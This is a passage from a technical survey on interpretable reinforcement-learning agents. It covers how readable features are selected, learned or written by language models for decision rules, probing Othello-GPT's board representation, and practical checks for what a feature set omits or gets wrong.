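This agent plays well until an engineer notices the error and repairs the extractor so that ball_height matches its name. The tree then holds the paddle's centre 8 to 12 pixels below the ball. The paddle reaches only 8 pixels above its centre, so the agent starts to miss and will keep missing until someone fits a new tree to the corrected feature.

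## Can a machine choose or learn the features and keep them readable?

Choosing features by hand takes expert time, and the expert may leave out a feature that matters, such as a vase, or keep a misleading one, such as a paddle. Researchers have tried automating parts of this work. Some programs select features from a list, and some learn what a feature's name should mean in a particular game. Others find the objects on the screen or write the features as code. In each case, people still make some choices, and these limit what a reader can learn about the agent.

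### Selecting features from a bank

Raman and colleagues start with a "bank" of yes-or-no features and use an algorithm to pick a fixed number of them. Trying every selection is infeasible because there are more than 10⁵⁴ ways to choose 57 features from the 228 in their Pong bank, and each would need its own training run.

Their algorithm, Decision-Relevant Selection (DRS), compares states by their Q-distance, which is the largest difference in value that any action has between the two states. (Abstraction error is the largest Q-distance among merged states.) DRS works as follows:

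1. Train an ordinary neural network on the task, and estimate its action values.
2. Let the network play, and record the states it reaches. Count states that agree on every feature in the bank as one. In Pong, 200,000 steps of play produced only 1,951 distinct states.
3. Compute the Q-distance for every pair of these states.
4. Find the selection of features that leaves the smallest total distance between pairs it cannot tell apart. The selection must also separate at least 75% of the pairs in which the network acts differently. If no selection can, lower that requirement in steps of five percentage points.
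5. Train a new agent that receives only the selected features.

In the ring of four states, DRS picks the feature "even" over "divisible by 3". "Even" merges only pairs with a distance of 0, while "divisible by 3" merges states 1, 2 and 4, whose pairs have distances of 1.9, 1.9 and 0, for a total of 3.8.

Raman and colleagues prove that a version of DRS that separates pairs strictly in order of their distance finds the selection with the lowest possible abstraction error. They dropped this ordering rule in the experiments because it lowered scores, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the algorithm they tested.

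They tested it on five tasks: CartPole, Pong, Boxing, MiniGrid (where the agent fetches a key to open a door) and controlling blood glucose in a simulated diabetes patient. The agents could use a quarter of each bank. When the features were always correct, DRS beat the best of three simpler selection methods by 159% in CartPole, 44% in glucose control, 28% in MiniGrid and 5% in Boxing. In MiniGrid, DRS usually chose three of the four features for the direction the agent faces. Two of the simpler methods never selected these features.

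DRS did poorly in Pong, but it was among the best methods there when neural networks predicted the features from images and sometimes got them wrong. Raman and colleagues suggest that the selected features make better use of uncertainty. Another possible reason is that their predictors pass on unrounded numbers. A network's output for "the ball is above 0" probably rises as the ball gets higher, so the agent may receive something close to the ball's height, whereas a correct feature gives only yes or no. Part of the good result could then come from leakage. The paper reports no comparison with rounded values.

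Wrong predictions lowered scores sharply in CartPole, where a score of 100 means balancing the pole for all 500 steps. Agents with three features reached 77 when each feature was 95% accurate, but no agent scored above 43 when accuracy was 85%. If the errors are independent, all three features are right in 0.95³ ≈ 86% of steps at 95% accuracy and 0.85³ ≈ 61% at 85%. Agents with only two features never scored above 38, so more accurate predictors can't make up for having too few features.

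Raman and colleagues also compared DRS with human selection on bird photographs labelled with 312 attributes, of which most researchers use the same hand-picked 112. When set to select 112 attributes, DRS picked exactly those, and with 80 it came within 0.6% of the same performance. But a much simpler method, which takes the attributes that vary most, also picked the same 112. This suggests that a machine could have made the selection instead of people, but it's weak evidence for DRS in particular.

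People still wrote the feature banks and set the thresholds. The CartPole bank has two cut-offs for the pole's angle, and if the useful one lies between them, no selection can recover it. The Pong bank includes the height of the opponent's paddle. Nothing in DRS rules it out, since a paddle that closely follows the ball separates states almost as well as the ball does. DRS would also drop a flower bed that doesn't affect the reward. The agent that uses the selected features is a neural network, with two layers of 256 units in Pong, so the reader gets a shorter list of inputs but no rule for how the agent chooses its actions.

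### Learning what a name means

GRAIL, the method of Shindo and colleagues, keeps the list of predicate names fixed and learns what each name means. "Left of" needs a different test in each of Kangaroo, Seaquest and Skiing, and GRAIL is meant to learn each test from play. A small neural network computes each predicate from the horizontal and vertical offsets between two objects.

Reward alone might teach the network to swap left and right. GRAIL therefore has a language model, either GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4, write a generic definition of each predicate as a short Python function. This prototype guides training through an added term in the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

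loss = L_reward + c · (1 − a · t/T) · L_align

L_reward is the usual loss, which falls as the agent earns more reward. L_align is the average disagreement between the network and the prototype over a 49 by 49 grid of offsets. The constant c sets the strength of the guidance, and t/T is the fraction of training completed. The guidance falls to zero by the end of training if a = 1 and stays constant if a = 0. Where the prototype's value is 1, an output of 0.9 adds −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.1 to the disagreement and an output of 0.1 adds 2.3, so a network that swaps left and right gets a large penalty.

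Training has two stages, because the agent can't learn which rules are useful until their predicates have meanings. In the first stage, Shindo and colleagues remove all enemies, let only the logic rules act and reward only the main goals. They then freeze the predicates' meanings, bring the enemies back and train a neural network alongside the rules. The table shows average scores after the first stage.

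| Source of the predicates' meaning | Kangaroo | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten tests | 3,683 | 983 |
| Claude's prototypes, unchanged | 910 | 559 |
| GPT-4o's prototypes, unchanged | 1,112 | 783 |
| Learned from reward alone | 1,280 | 953 |
| GRAIL with Claude | 3,625 | 981 |
| GRAIL with GPT-4o | 3,540 | 874 |

The prototypes were reasonable definitions that didn't fit the game. In Kangaroo, GPT-4o's "left of ladder" covered nearly the whole width of a floor but too little of its height, and Claude's covered nearly the whole height of the screen but stopped too close to the ladder. GRAIL corrected both. In Skiing, it raised the score with Claude's prototypes from −5,388 to −5,021 but slightly lowered the score with GPT-4o's, from −5,171 to −5,253. Starting from Claude's prototypes, GRAIL learned that "left of a flag" should include the area above the flag, because a skier has to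 steer before reaching it.

Training predicates to increase reward can make them less faithful to their intended meanings. In Kangaroo, agents reached more goals as their predicates moved away from the prototypes. Some of that movement is desirable, since a generic "left" ignores platforms. But in some runs, left_of_ladder responded to a ladder on another platform. The predicate on_ladder was biased towards the top platform whichever ladder it referred to, probably because reaching the top earned so much reward. These faults typically appeared when c was too low. Shindo and colleagues found them by drawing each predicate as a heat map over the screen, which is possible because each predicate depends on only two numbers. A predicate computed from a whole image would be much harder to inspect.

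In the full games, neither GRAIL nor the handwritten tests were consistently better at the goals the designers cared about. In Kangaroo, GRAIL with Claude had the highest score, 8,155, but reached the joey only 0.79 times per episode, against 3.48 for the handwritten tests. In Seaquest, where the player has to rescue six divers, the handwritten tests had the highest score, 4,706, but never completed a rescue, while GRAIL with GPT-4o completed 1.05 per episode. These figures are averages over three training runs.

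GRAIL doesn't choose which predicates exist, and it takes its object lists from OCAtari. If the vocabulary has no predicate for a falling coconut, GRAIL can't add one.

### Finding objects first and naming them later

An agent that starts from pixels has to find the objects itself. In Grandien and colleagues' 2024 SCoBots, the SPACE network learns to do this by compressing and reconstructing each frame, describing the background and each object separately. A clustering step then sorts the objects into numbered groups.

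A rule about "group 2" would be no more readable than one about F₇. Grandien and colleagues took the number of groups from OCAtari, then named each group by comparing it with a small sample of objects that OCAtari had labelled. They acknowledge that this isn't fully unsupervised, although the labels only supply names, which a reader needs to understand the agent.

Errors from learning the objects and from distilling the network into rules compounded. In Boxing, a network with OCAtari's objects and the full feature list scored 93.0. Replacing the objects with learned ones reduced the score to 65.0, and distilling the original network into rules reduced it only to 91.2. Doing both reduced it to 51.8, a bigger loss than the two separate losses combined. The rules were also hard to read because there were many of them, their conditions were long, and several rules with different actions could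 apply at once.

General-purpose vision models have improved since then. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) cites one, SAM2, that scores up to 90%, without task-specific training, on a standard measure of how well it outlines objects. The paper's own agents still receive ready-made object lists. In one test, the researchers hid 10% of detections and added random errors of about 3 pixels. When this noise appeared only after training, every agent tested on Seaquest did much worse, although those guided by rules still rescued a fair number of divers.

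*ConceptTree* (2026) applies a similar design to robots with cameras. One layer turns the image into named concepts, and a decision tree uses them to choose a skill. People can inspect and change the decision at the level of individual concepts. But the tree only chooses the skill, and a reader also needs to know how the robot carries it out.

### How many decisions leave the readable part?

A designer who can't find features for everything can leave the rest to a neural network. Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *BlendRL*, combine the two by a weighted average:

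π(s) = β · π_neural(pixels) + (1 − β) · π_logic(objects)

Each π gives a probability for every action, and β is the network's share of control. In Kangaroo, readable rules raise β when a monkey or a coconut is close. If β is 0.8 and the network gives "punch" a probability of 0.9 while the logic rules give it 0, the agent punches with probability 0.72. A reader can learn from the rules why the network is in control, but not why the agent punches.

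To test how well the network fills such gaps, the team had a language model write the logic rules without telling it that the player can punch monkeys in Kangaroo, shoot enemies in Seaquest or jump over barrels in Donkey Kong. On a scale where a human scores 100, BlendRL still scored 474 in Kangaroo, while NUDGE, which uses only rules, scored 112. The network had evidently learned skills that the rules lacked. But Delfosse and colleagues had to correct their earlier Kangaroo agents, which punched monkeys for points, and in BlendRL that behaviour would come from the network, which nobody can read.

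The network's share can also change during training. In Seaquest, BlendRL agents first relied mainly on their logic rules, then shifted towards the network as they survived long enough to meet more enemies. A reader who judged the agent by its play early in training would overestimate how much of its later behaviour the rules explain.

NEXUS, the system of Emunds and colleagues, divides the work differently. Readable rules choose a skill at every step, and a separate neural network for each skill chooses the joystick action. Their rules for Seaquest amount to this:

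```
if oxygen is low or all divers are on board: surface
else if an enemy is close: fight
else if a diver is available: rescue
else: fight
```

This takes 4 rules with 4 conditions in total, compared with 16 rules and 46 conditions for NUDGE. As with the imaginary best_move feature, though, much of the saving comes from moving decisions out of the rules, since a network chooses every movement. Emunds and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that people can read why the agent chose a skill and what the skill's training rewarded.

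In a more flexible version, the rules can allow several skills at once, and another network picks among them. The published frequencies for Seaquest imply that this network had a choice in about 67% to 77% of steps. The agent rescued divers in 20% of steps, which was 30% of the steps in which the rules allowed it, so they allowed it in about 67% of all steps. It surfaced in 7% of steps, which was 70% of its opportunities, so the rules allowed surfacing in about 10% of steps. Fighting was always allowed, so the network had a choice whenever the rules also allowed rescuing or surfacing. Scores dropped noticeably when the team replaced the network's choices with random ones.

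The readable layer did improve behaviour. Agents with the strict rules rescued 12.4 divers per game, compared with 4.8 for an ordinary network trained by the same basic method. With all enemies removed, the ordinary network scored 0 and the agents with rules scored about 9,400. BlendRL rescued more divers than the agents with strict rules, both in the normal game (15.8) and with the enemies removed (55.6 compared with 41.0). Emunds and colleagues attribute BlendRL's performance in such simplified games largely to extensive hard-coded logic.

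Skill names can also mislead. The "fight" skill in Seaquest earns 1 point of training reward whenever the game score rises and loses 1 when the submarine is destroyed. Delivering divers also raises the score, so the skill may learn to do more than fight.

### Features that language models write

Emunds and colleagues gave GPT-4o the game's manual and a description of the available object data, and it proposed the skills, their rewards and the rules for choosing among them. In its draft, the "fight" skill earned a reward when the number of enemies fell. The team then merged skills, changed rewards (including this one), set distance thresholds and reordered priorities. For Crafter, a survival game inspired by Minecraft, people wrote all the skill rewards.

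One function in the draft, num_divers_collected, shows why such checks are necessary. It returns six minus the number of divers in a list of diver positions. If that list holds the divers in the water, as its name suggests, the function returns 6 whenever no diver is in sight, and the draft policy would then send an empty submarine to the surface. In the final version, the team used the game's own count of collected divers. The draft feature doesn't match its name, but anyone who reads its one line of code can find the error.

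It isn't always clear how much of this work a machine did. According to the BlendRL paper, GPT-4o wrote the predicates and the Python code that implements them, guided by examples from NUDGE. But the GRAIL paper, which shares three authors with the BlendRL paper, says that experts wrote the same predicates by hand.

In *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models*, Poesia and Sampaio (2025) use a language model to write features for a decision tree. Each feature is a function that turns a data point into a number, which the tree uses in its tests. In one of their two methods, the language model proposes new features whenever the tree has to split a group of examples further, so the feature bank can grow during training, unlike the one in DRS. The method learns from labelled examples, so an agent would first need something to imitate, such as a trained network.

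Other researchers have language models write the whole policy. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a coding agent (a language model that writes and runs programs) reads the environment's source code, writes a policy as a program and improves it by trying it out. An agent that reads Pong's code could see at once that the opponent follows the ball, which COMET failed to recover from recorded play. But the game's programmers still chose the variables in that code, and a physical environment such as a kitchen has no source code for a robot to read.

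*Embodied Turing Machines* (2026) covers robots, whose programs must measure the state from sensors. The program keeps the results in named variables, and when a measurement is wrong, coding agents correct the code that produces it. This makes φ as open to inspection as ρ. But correcting a measurement can break rules that use it, as in the Pong example, where repairing the ball's height made a well-adapted tree miss. A coding agent that repairs a measurement should therefore also test every rule that uses it.

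### Reading features out of a trained network

All these methods set the features before or during training. Researchers can also train a network freely and then look for readable features inside it. The best-studied example is Othello-GPT, introduced in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). In the board game Othello, two players place black and white discs on a grid of 64 squares and capture discs by enclosing them. Othello-GPT is a small language model that learned to predict legal next moves. It received only lists of moves, such as "A4", with no information that a board exists.

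Researchers test whether the network nevertheless tracks the board by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts each square's state from the network's internal numbers. The original team trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. A linear probe, which can only compute weighted sums, did badly, but a probe with an extra layer did well, so the team concluded that the network stores the board in a non-linear form.

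Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed the question. They asked whether each disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the other player ("yours"). The best accuracy at any layer of the network was:

| Description of a square | Linear probe | Probe with an extra layer |
|---|---|---|
| Black, white or empty | 75.0% | 98.7% |
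| Mine, yours or empty | 99.6% | not reported |

Always guessing the most likely state for that square and turn gives 61.8%.

Labelling discs "mine" and "yours" gives the same information as labelling them black and white if one knows whose turn it is, but the first description is much easier to recover because colour depends on a product. Let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be +1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. A disc's colour is then m × t, where +1 means black. A weighted sum of m and t can't compute this product, but an extra layer can. As with the heights of the ball and paddle in Pong, a change of variables made a complicated description simple. Here the network's own variables were readable, and they fitted better than the colours people first thought of.

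A successful probe doesn't prove that the network uses what the probe finds. Nanda and colleagues therefore edited the network's internal numbers to switch a chosen square from "yours" to "mine", then compared its predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The network averaged 2.72 errors per position without the edit and 0.10 with it. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports a case where this test failed. A probe could recover the board from a single-layer network, but the network chose its moves without using that information, since editing it didn't change the predicted moves to match.

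Even in the full network, the board features don't explain everything. Late in the game, the network often computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it also uses simpler cues when few squares are empty. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found that seven language models trained on Othello learned similar board features, so these features aren't specific to one network.

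Othello-GPT was trained to predict legal moves, not to win, so it is only indirect evidence about agents that learn from reward. People also still choose which features to look for, because each probe needs labelled examples of its feature. A probe trained to label discs as black or white, for example, could not have labelled them as "mine", meaning the current player's.

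## How can someone check what a feature set leaves out or gets wrong?

People may rely on a rule whose features were chosen by another person, an algorithm or a language model. Several checks can expose faults in those features that a close reading of the rule cannot. It makes sense to start with checks that need only paper or old recordings, and to leave experiments and hand-labelling until there is a specific suspicion to test.

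### Write down the list and what it does not mention

The easiest check is to make a table with one row per feature, giving its exact definition, the sensor or memory cell it comes from, and why the designer included it. The table should also mark values that nobody measured. Zytek and colleagues found that satellite experts needed to know which readings a program had filled in where data were missing.

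A second list covers the people, animals and objects that the agent can affect but that no feature describes. Saisubramanian and colleagues recount how a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea caught the hair of a woman asleep on the floor after mistaking it for dust. The problem emerged only after the product reached Asia. A designer who has always slept in a bed might never list "person lying on the floor", so it helps to ask people who will live with the machine. Saisubramanian and colleagues also point out that a side effect can be rare overall but frequent for a few users. For example, a robot that dirties rugs when it pushes boxes across them does little harm in most buildings but a lot in a house full of rugs.

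Writing both lists takes a few hours. They reveal unexplained choices, such as the inclusion of the paddle's jerk among VIPER's features, but not problems that nobody writing them thinks of. They also can't show whether an omission matters.

### Group the runs by their features

An agent with a fixed rule acts the same way whenever its features have the same values. If two runs with identical feature values end differently, one well and one badly, the cause is either chance or something the features leave out. To look for missing features, a team can record many runs, group those with identical values and compare the outcomes within each group. The team has to measure those outcomes using information outside the features, and preferably outside the reward too.

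Suppose a hospital robot carries drinks to the wards. Its two features are whether the route is long and whether the cup is full. Nurses note any spills. These numbers are invented:

| Route | Cup | Runs | Runs with a spill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Half full | 300 | 0 |
| Short | Full | 200 | 2 |
| Long | Half full | 250 | 1 |
| Long | Full | 250 | 20 |

The last group stands out, because 250 runs that were identical to the robot included 20 spills. The team compares them with the cleaners' log:

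| Long route, full cup | Runs | Runs with a spill | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor washed within the past hour | 50 | 18 | 36% |
| Floor not washed recently | 200 | 2 | 1% |

If washing made no difference, about 4 of the 20 spills would fall in those 50 runs, and the probability of 18 or more would be below one in a billion. The features therefore omit either the wet floor or something that tends to occur with it, such as a busy time of day. A team that tests 100 unrelated variables should expect about five to pass the usual 5% significance test by chance, so it should confirm any that pass on new runs.

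The group with no spills also needs care, because its true spill rate may not be zero. If that rate is p, the probability of 300 clean runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/300, or 1%. More generally, after n independent runs without a harm, one can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/n (the "rule of three"). Bounding the rate at 0.1% would take 3,000 clean runs. The bound holds only for conditions like those tested, so the 1% does not apply to wet floors if nobody washed the floor on the short route during those 300 runs.

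This check takes little work if recordings already exist. Measured quantities such as position rarely repeat exactly, so the team can group runs by the path they take through the decision tree. If runs in the same group differ, the team should first check whether a listed feature that the tree ignores explains the difference. For tasks with many steps, it can group single moments instead of whole runs and compare what happens in the next few seconds.

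The abstraction error of Raman and colleagues is a related test, but it depends on the reward, so it would miss a spill that doesn't reduce the robot's reward.

A language model could suggest the missing feature. *LLMs as Feature Engineers for Text-and-Tabular Prediction* (2026) gives a language model pairs of examples that a predictor has ranked the wrong way round and asks for a feature that separates them. It also includes some correctly ranked pairs, so that the language model doesn't duplicate what the predictor already captures. The same approach might work with two runs that have the same feature values but end differently, as long as the language model gets a fuller description of each run.

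### Measure how complete the features are

Another check is to compare the readable policy with a neural network that receives raw observations. If the readable policy scores lower, the cause could be its features or its rule. Training a second network on only the features helps separate the two. The score gap between the two networks mostly reflects what φ leaves out, and the gap between the feature network and the readable policy mostly reflects the limits of ρ. This separation is approximate because networks also differ in how easily they train.

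Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, turn this kind of comparison into a score for classifiers:

completeness = (A_features − A_random) / (A_model − A_random)

Completeness is (A_features − A_random) / (A_model − A_random), where A_model is the accuracy of the original network, A_random is the accuracy of guessing, and A_features is the best accuracy achievable from the features alone. To estimate A_features, a small network is trained to convert the feature values back into the original network's internal numbers, and the rest of the original network then produces the answer. If the original is right 90% of the time, guessing is right 50% of the time and the features allow 80%, completeness is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. On film reviews, four concepts reached a completeness of 0.97.

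The completeness score can differ greatly from the share of relevant features that a list contains. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a model that answers yes when an odd number of independent yes-or-no concepts are present, each present half the time. Leaving out a single concept reduces accuracy to 50% and completeness to 0, however many others remain. A feature that matters in only 1% of states hardly affects the score. If the model is always right and guessing is right half the time, predictions made without that feature could be wrong in all of those states and completeness would still be 0.49/0.5 = 0.98.

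Training the extra network can be slow. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) shows that, for one yes-or-no concept and a model with two possible answers, it is enough to know how often the model gives each answer when the concept is present and when it is absent. Suppose the concept is present half the time, and the model answers yes in 90% of those cases and no in 80% of the others. The best guess of the model's answer is yes when the concept is present and no when it is absent, which is right 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 80% = 85% of the time.

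A team can group recorded states by their features, find the most common action that an agent's network takes in each group, and count how often the network takes that action. If it does so in 92% of the recorded states, no rule that uses only those features can match the network more often than that. The other 8% are good places to look for what the features omit. The figure is meaningless if almost every group contains a single state, because the match is then automatically close to 100%.

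A high score shows that the features are enough to predict the network's actions in the recorded states, but not that the network uses them. In ordinary Pong, for example, the ball's height would almost perfectly predict the actions of a network that instead copies the opponent's paddle. Leakage can also raise the score.

### Change one thing in the environment

A readable rule lets people predict an experiment's result before they run it. If a Pong agent's rule compares the ball with its own paddle, freezing the opponent should not change how the agent responds to the ball. The tester writes this prediction down, changes only the opponent, and checks whether the agent responds as predicted. HackAtari's lazy opponent is a test of this kind.

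As in the tests by Blüml and colleagues, the change should not make the task harder for people. Editing a game's memory adds almost nothing to the running time, but in a hospital someone has to wet the floor and stay nearby to mop it up.

The tester also has to check the consequences of the agent's movements. The vase robot would pass a test of its movements alone, because its rule correctly implies that adding a vase won't change its route, but it would still break the vase. Changing one thing at a time can also miss faults that appear only when two conditions hold at once. Testing pairs takes many more trials, since a scene with 20 objects allows 20 single changes and 190 pairs.

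### Overwrite a feature's value

A tester can also change the number that the decision rule receives, without moving the ball. In an ordinary decision tree, the action follows from that number by definition, so this check only confirms that the running program is the published tree and that nothing else affects the action. The check takes minutes and is more informative for agents that also contain a neural network.

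Overwriting a feature is more useful when combined with a change to the game itself. In one test, the tester moves the ball far enough that the agent should switch from down to up, changes nothing else, and checks the next action. In a separate test, the tester leaves the ball where it was and overwrites ball_height with the ball's new height from the first test.

| Moving the ball in the game | Overwriting ball_height | What to suspect |
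|---|---|---|
| Action switches | Action switches | No fault in this situation |
| No change | Action switches | The extractor is not reading the ball |
| Action switches | No change | Another input carries the ball's height |
| No change | No change | The rule does not use the ball here |

The imaginary agent whose "target height" secretly comes from the opponent's paddle would land in the second row.

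A tester can also replace wrong values with correct ones and see whether the agent improves. Raman and colleagues prove that if two agents have each adapted as well as possible to their features' accuracy, and two further assumptions hold, the agent whose features have the lower abstraction error does at least as well as the other, whatever share of the features someone corrects. If correct values make an agent worse, its rule has probably adapted to the extractor's mistakes, as in the Pong tree that compensated for a ball placed 10 pixels too high. This test can't reveal anything about a feature that isn't on the list.

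### Compare the extractor with independent labels

People can check whether features are accurate by labeling a sample of raw observations themselves and comparing their labels with the extractor's output. The labels have to be independent of the extractor's designers, unlike those used to compute OCAtari's accuracy score.

Average accuracy can hide a serious fault. If a person stands in the robot's way in 1% of frames, an extractor that always outputs "no person" is 99% accurate. More generally, Raman and colleagues prove that for any features that are less than perfectly accurate, some pattern of errors gives the same description to the two states that differ most in value.

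Labelling is the most laborious check, so it helps to choose the frames carefully. A random sample of 1,000 frames would contain only about ten with a person in the way. Even if the extractor got all ten right, its error rate in such frames could be as high as 26%, since an extractor with that error rate would get all ten right about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰). Labelling 300 frames with a person in the way, and finding no errors, would lower that upper limit to 1%. Finding 300 such frames is hard because the extractor can't be trusted to pick them out, so the team may have to stage them.

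### Explanations that admit a gap

Some systems can detect that their vocabulary is too small. *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) describes one that explains an agent's plan in concepts that users supply. When a user proposes a different plan, the system looks for a concept that explains why that plan would fail. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the player might ask why the agent jumps over a skull instead of walking left.

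1. List the concepts that are false at the moment when walking left fails. Suppose these are "on a ladder" and "holding the key".
2. Use the game to sample nearby situations in which walking left works.
3. Cross off every concept that is false in one of those situations. If the player can walk left without a ladder or a key, both concepts go.
4. If any concept survives, offer it as the explanation. If none does, report that the vocabulary is incomplete.

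Adding the concept "no skull on the left" fills the gap because it is false when the move fails and true whenever the move works. For plans that work but are too inefficient, a similar search looks for concepts that explain the inefficiency.

The search found the right concept in all its tests on Montezuma's Revenge and on variants of Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, but the vocabulary in those tests contained the right concept. If the vocabulary lacks it, an irrelevant concept may happen to be true in every sampled situation, and the user would get a wrong explanation instead of a warning. The full method attaches a probability to each explanation to allow for errors in recognising concepts. For one very common concept, that probability reached only 0.51, because a concept that is nearly always true will be true when a move works, whether or not the move depends on it.

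In a Sokoban variant, 23 students who received these explanations finished in 44 seconds on average, while 25 who received importance maps took 134 seconds. But the method works only if its model of the task includes the failure or penalty to be explained. If the model treats walking through a vase as an ordinary step, the method cannot identify it as a failure.

### Learning a new feature from a correction

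People often notice a missing feature when they watch a robot do something wrong. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) uses such moments to extend the feature list. In its example, a robot arm carries a cup of coffee over a laptop, and a person pushes the arm away. The robot estimates how well its known features explain the push. If the fit is poor, it infers that a feature is missing and prompts the person for "feature traces". For each trace, the person starts with the arm above the laptop, where the missing feature is strong, and guides it away until the distance seems safe.

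A neural network then learns to give each point a number between 0 and 1 that falls along each trace. Every pair of points on a trace is a training example, because the earlier point should have the higher value. A trace of 39 points, the average length in one experiment, gives 39 × 38/2 = 741 comparisons. The robot then uses the original push to calculate how much weight to give the new feature.

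Rewards learned this way were closer to the true ones than rewards learned from full demonstrations of the task. Twelve people new to the method also taught useful features in a simulator, using ten traces per feature. But they all had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which features to teach. Bobu and colleagues expect people would struggle to teach a feature as abstract as comfort. The new feature is a neural network, so its name needs the same checks as any other learned feature's name. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method so that people can teach features one at a time before the robot learns any reward.

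Pushing a robot's arm away from a laptop can be an ambiguous correction, because it also changes the arm's posture and its distance from the table's edge. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) let people move the laptop instead while the robot repeats the same motion. In one test with a harmless cup next to the laptop, none of the models learned from arm corrections that only the laptop mattered. One model did learn this from corrections that moved the laptop. It used relations that people had designed, such as the distance to each object, while the models that had to learn relations themselves marked too large an area as dangerous. The researchers made all the corrections themselves, so it is unclear how well the method would work for others.

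Language models offer a faster way to correct a feature set. Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) used one to add features in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) also lets the model broaden and remove features. After the correction "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", the model can add the distance to the laptop as a feature, broaden it to cover all electronic devices, and remove a feature about a wooden bowl. On a navigation task that needed all three kinds of edit, this system scored 0.99, where 1 is the best possible behaviour, and the method that only adds features scored 0.69.

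The language model writes each new feature as code, which people can read. But it relies on common sense, which the researchers say fails for personal or unusual preferences. Removing features is also risky, because an object left out now, such as the bowl, may matter to someone else later.

Other robots ask about features that people have neglected to demonstrate. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, assume that a feature people care about will vary little between demonstrations. If the cup always stays upright but passes the laptop at widely varying distances, the robot says it is unsure about the laptop and requests new demonstrations. In a study with 12 people, demonstrations given after such a message raised the robot's score by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1, while unguided ones lowered it by 0.018. The effect was small but consistent, and the message always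 named the right feature. The method can't discover a feature that is missing from its initial list of candidates. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), in which people answer targeted questions about their preferences, also starts from a list of candidates.

### Someone has to choose what to measure

Every check requires a measurement from outside the feature set. In the hospital example, the team learned from the nurses' notes that something was missing, and the cleaners' log suggested what it was. Without the log, the team would know only that identical runs ended differently. If it lacked the notes too, all 1,000 deliveries would appear successful, and the records could be exactly the same whether the hospital had many spills or none.

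Methods that learn new features have the same limit. Bobu and colleagues' robot could learn to avoid the laptop because its raw input included the position of every object in the scene. If that input had left out the laptop, the robot could not have learned to avoid it wherever it stood, no matter how many traces it was given.

People other than the designers can also supply the outside measurement. Saisubramanian and colleagues set up a public collection of side effects that researchers have encountered, which gives other teams things to look for. They warn that user feedback is expensive to collect and can be biased or late. A team can also use video to count spills it never thought to log, provided the camera captured the floor.
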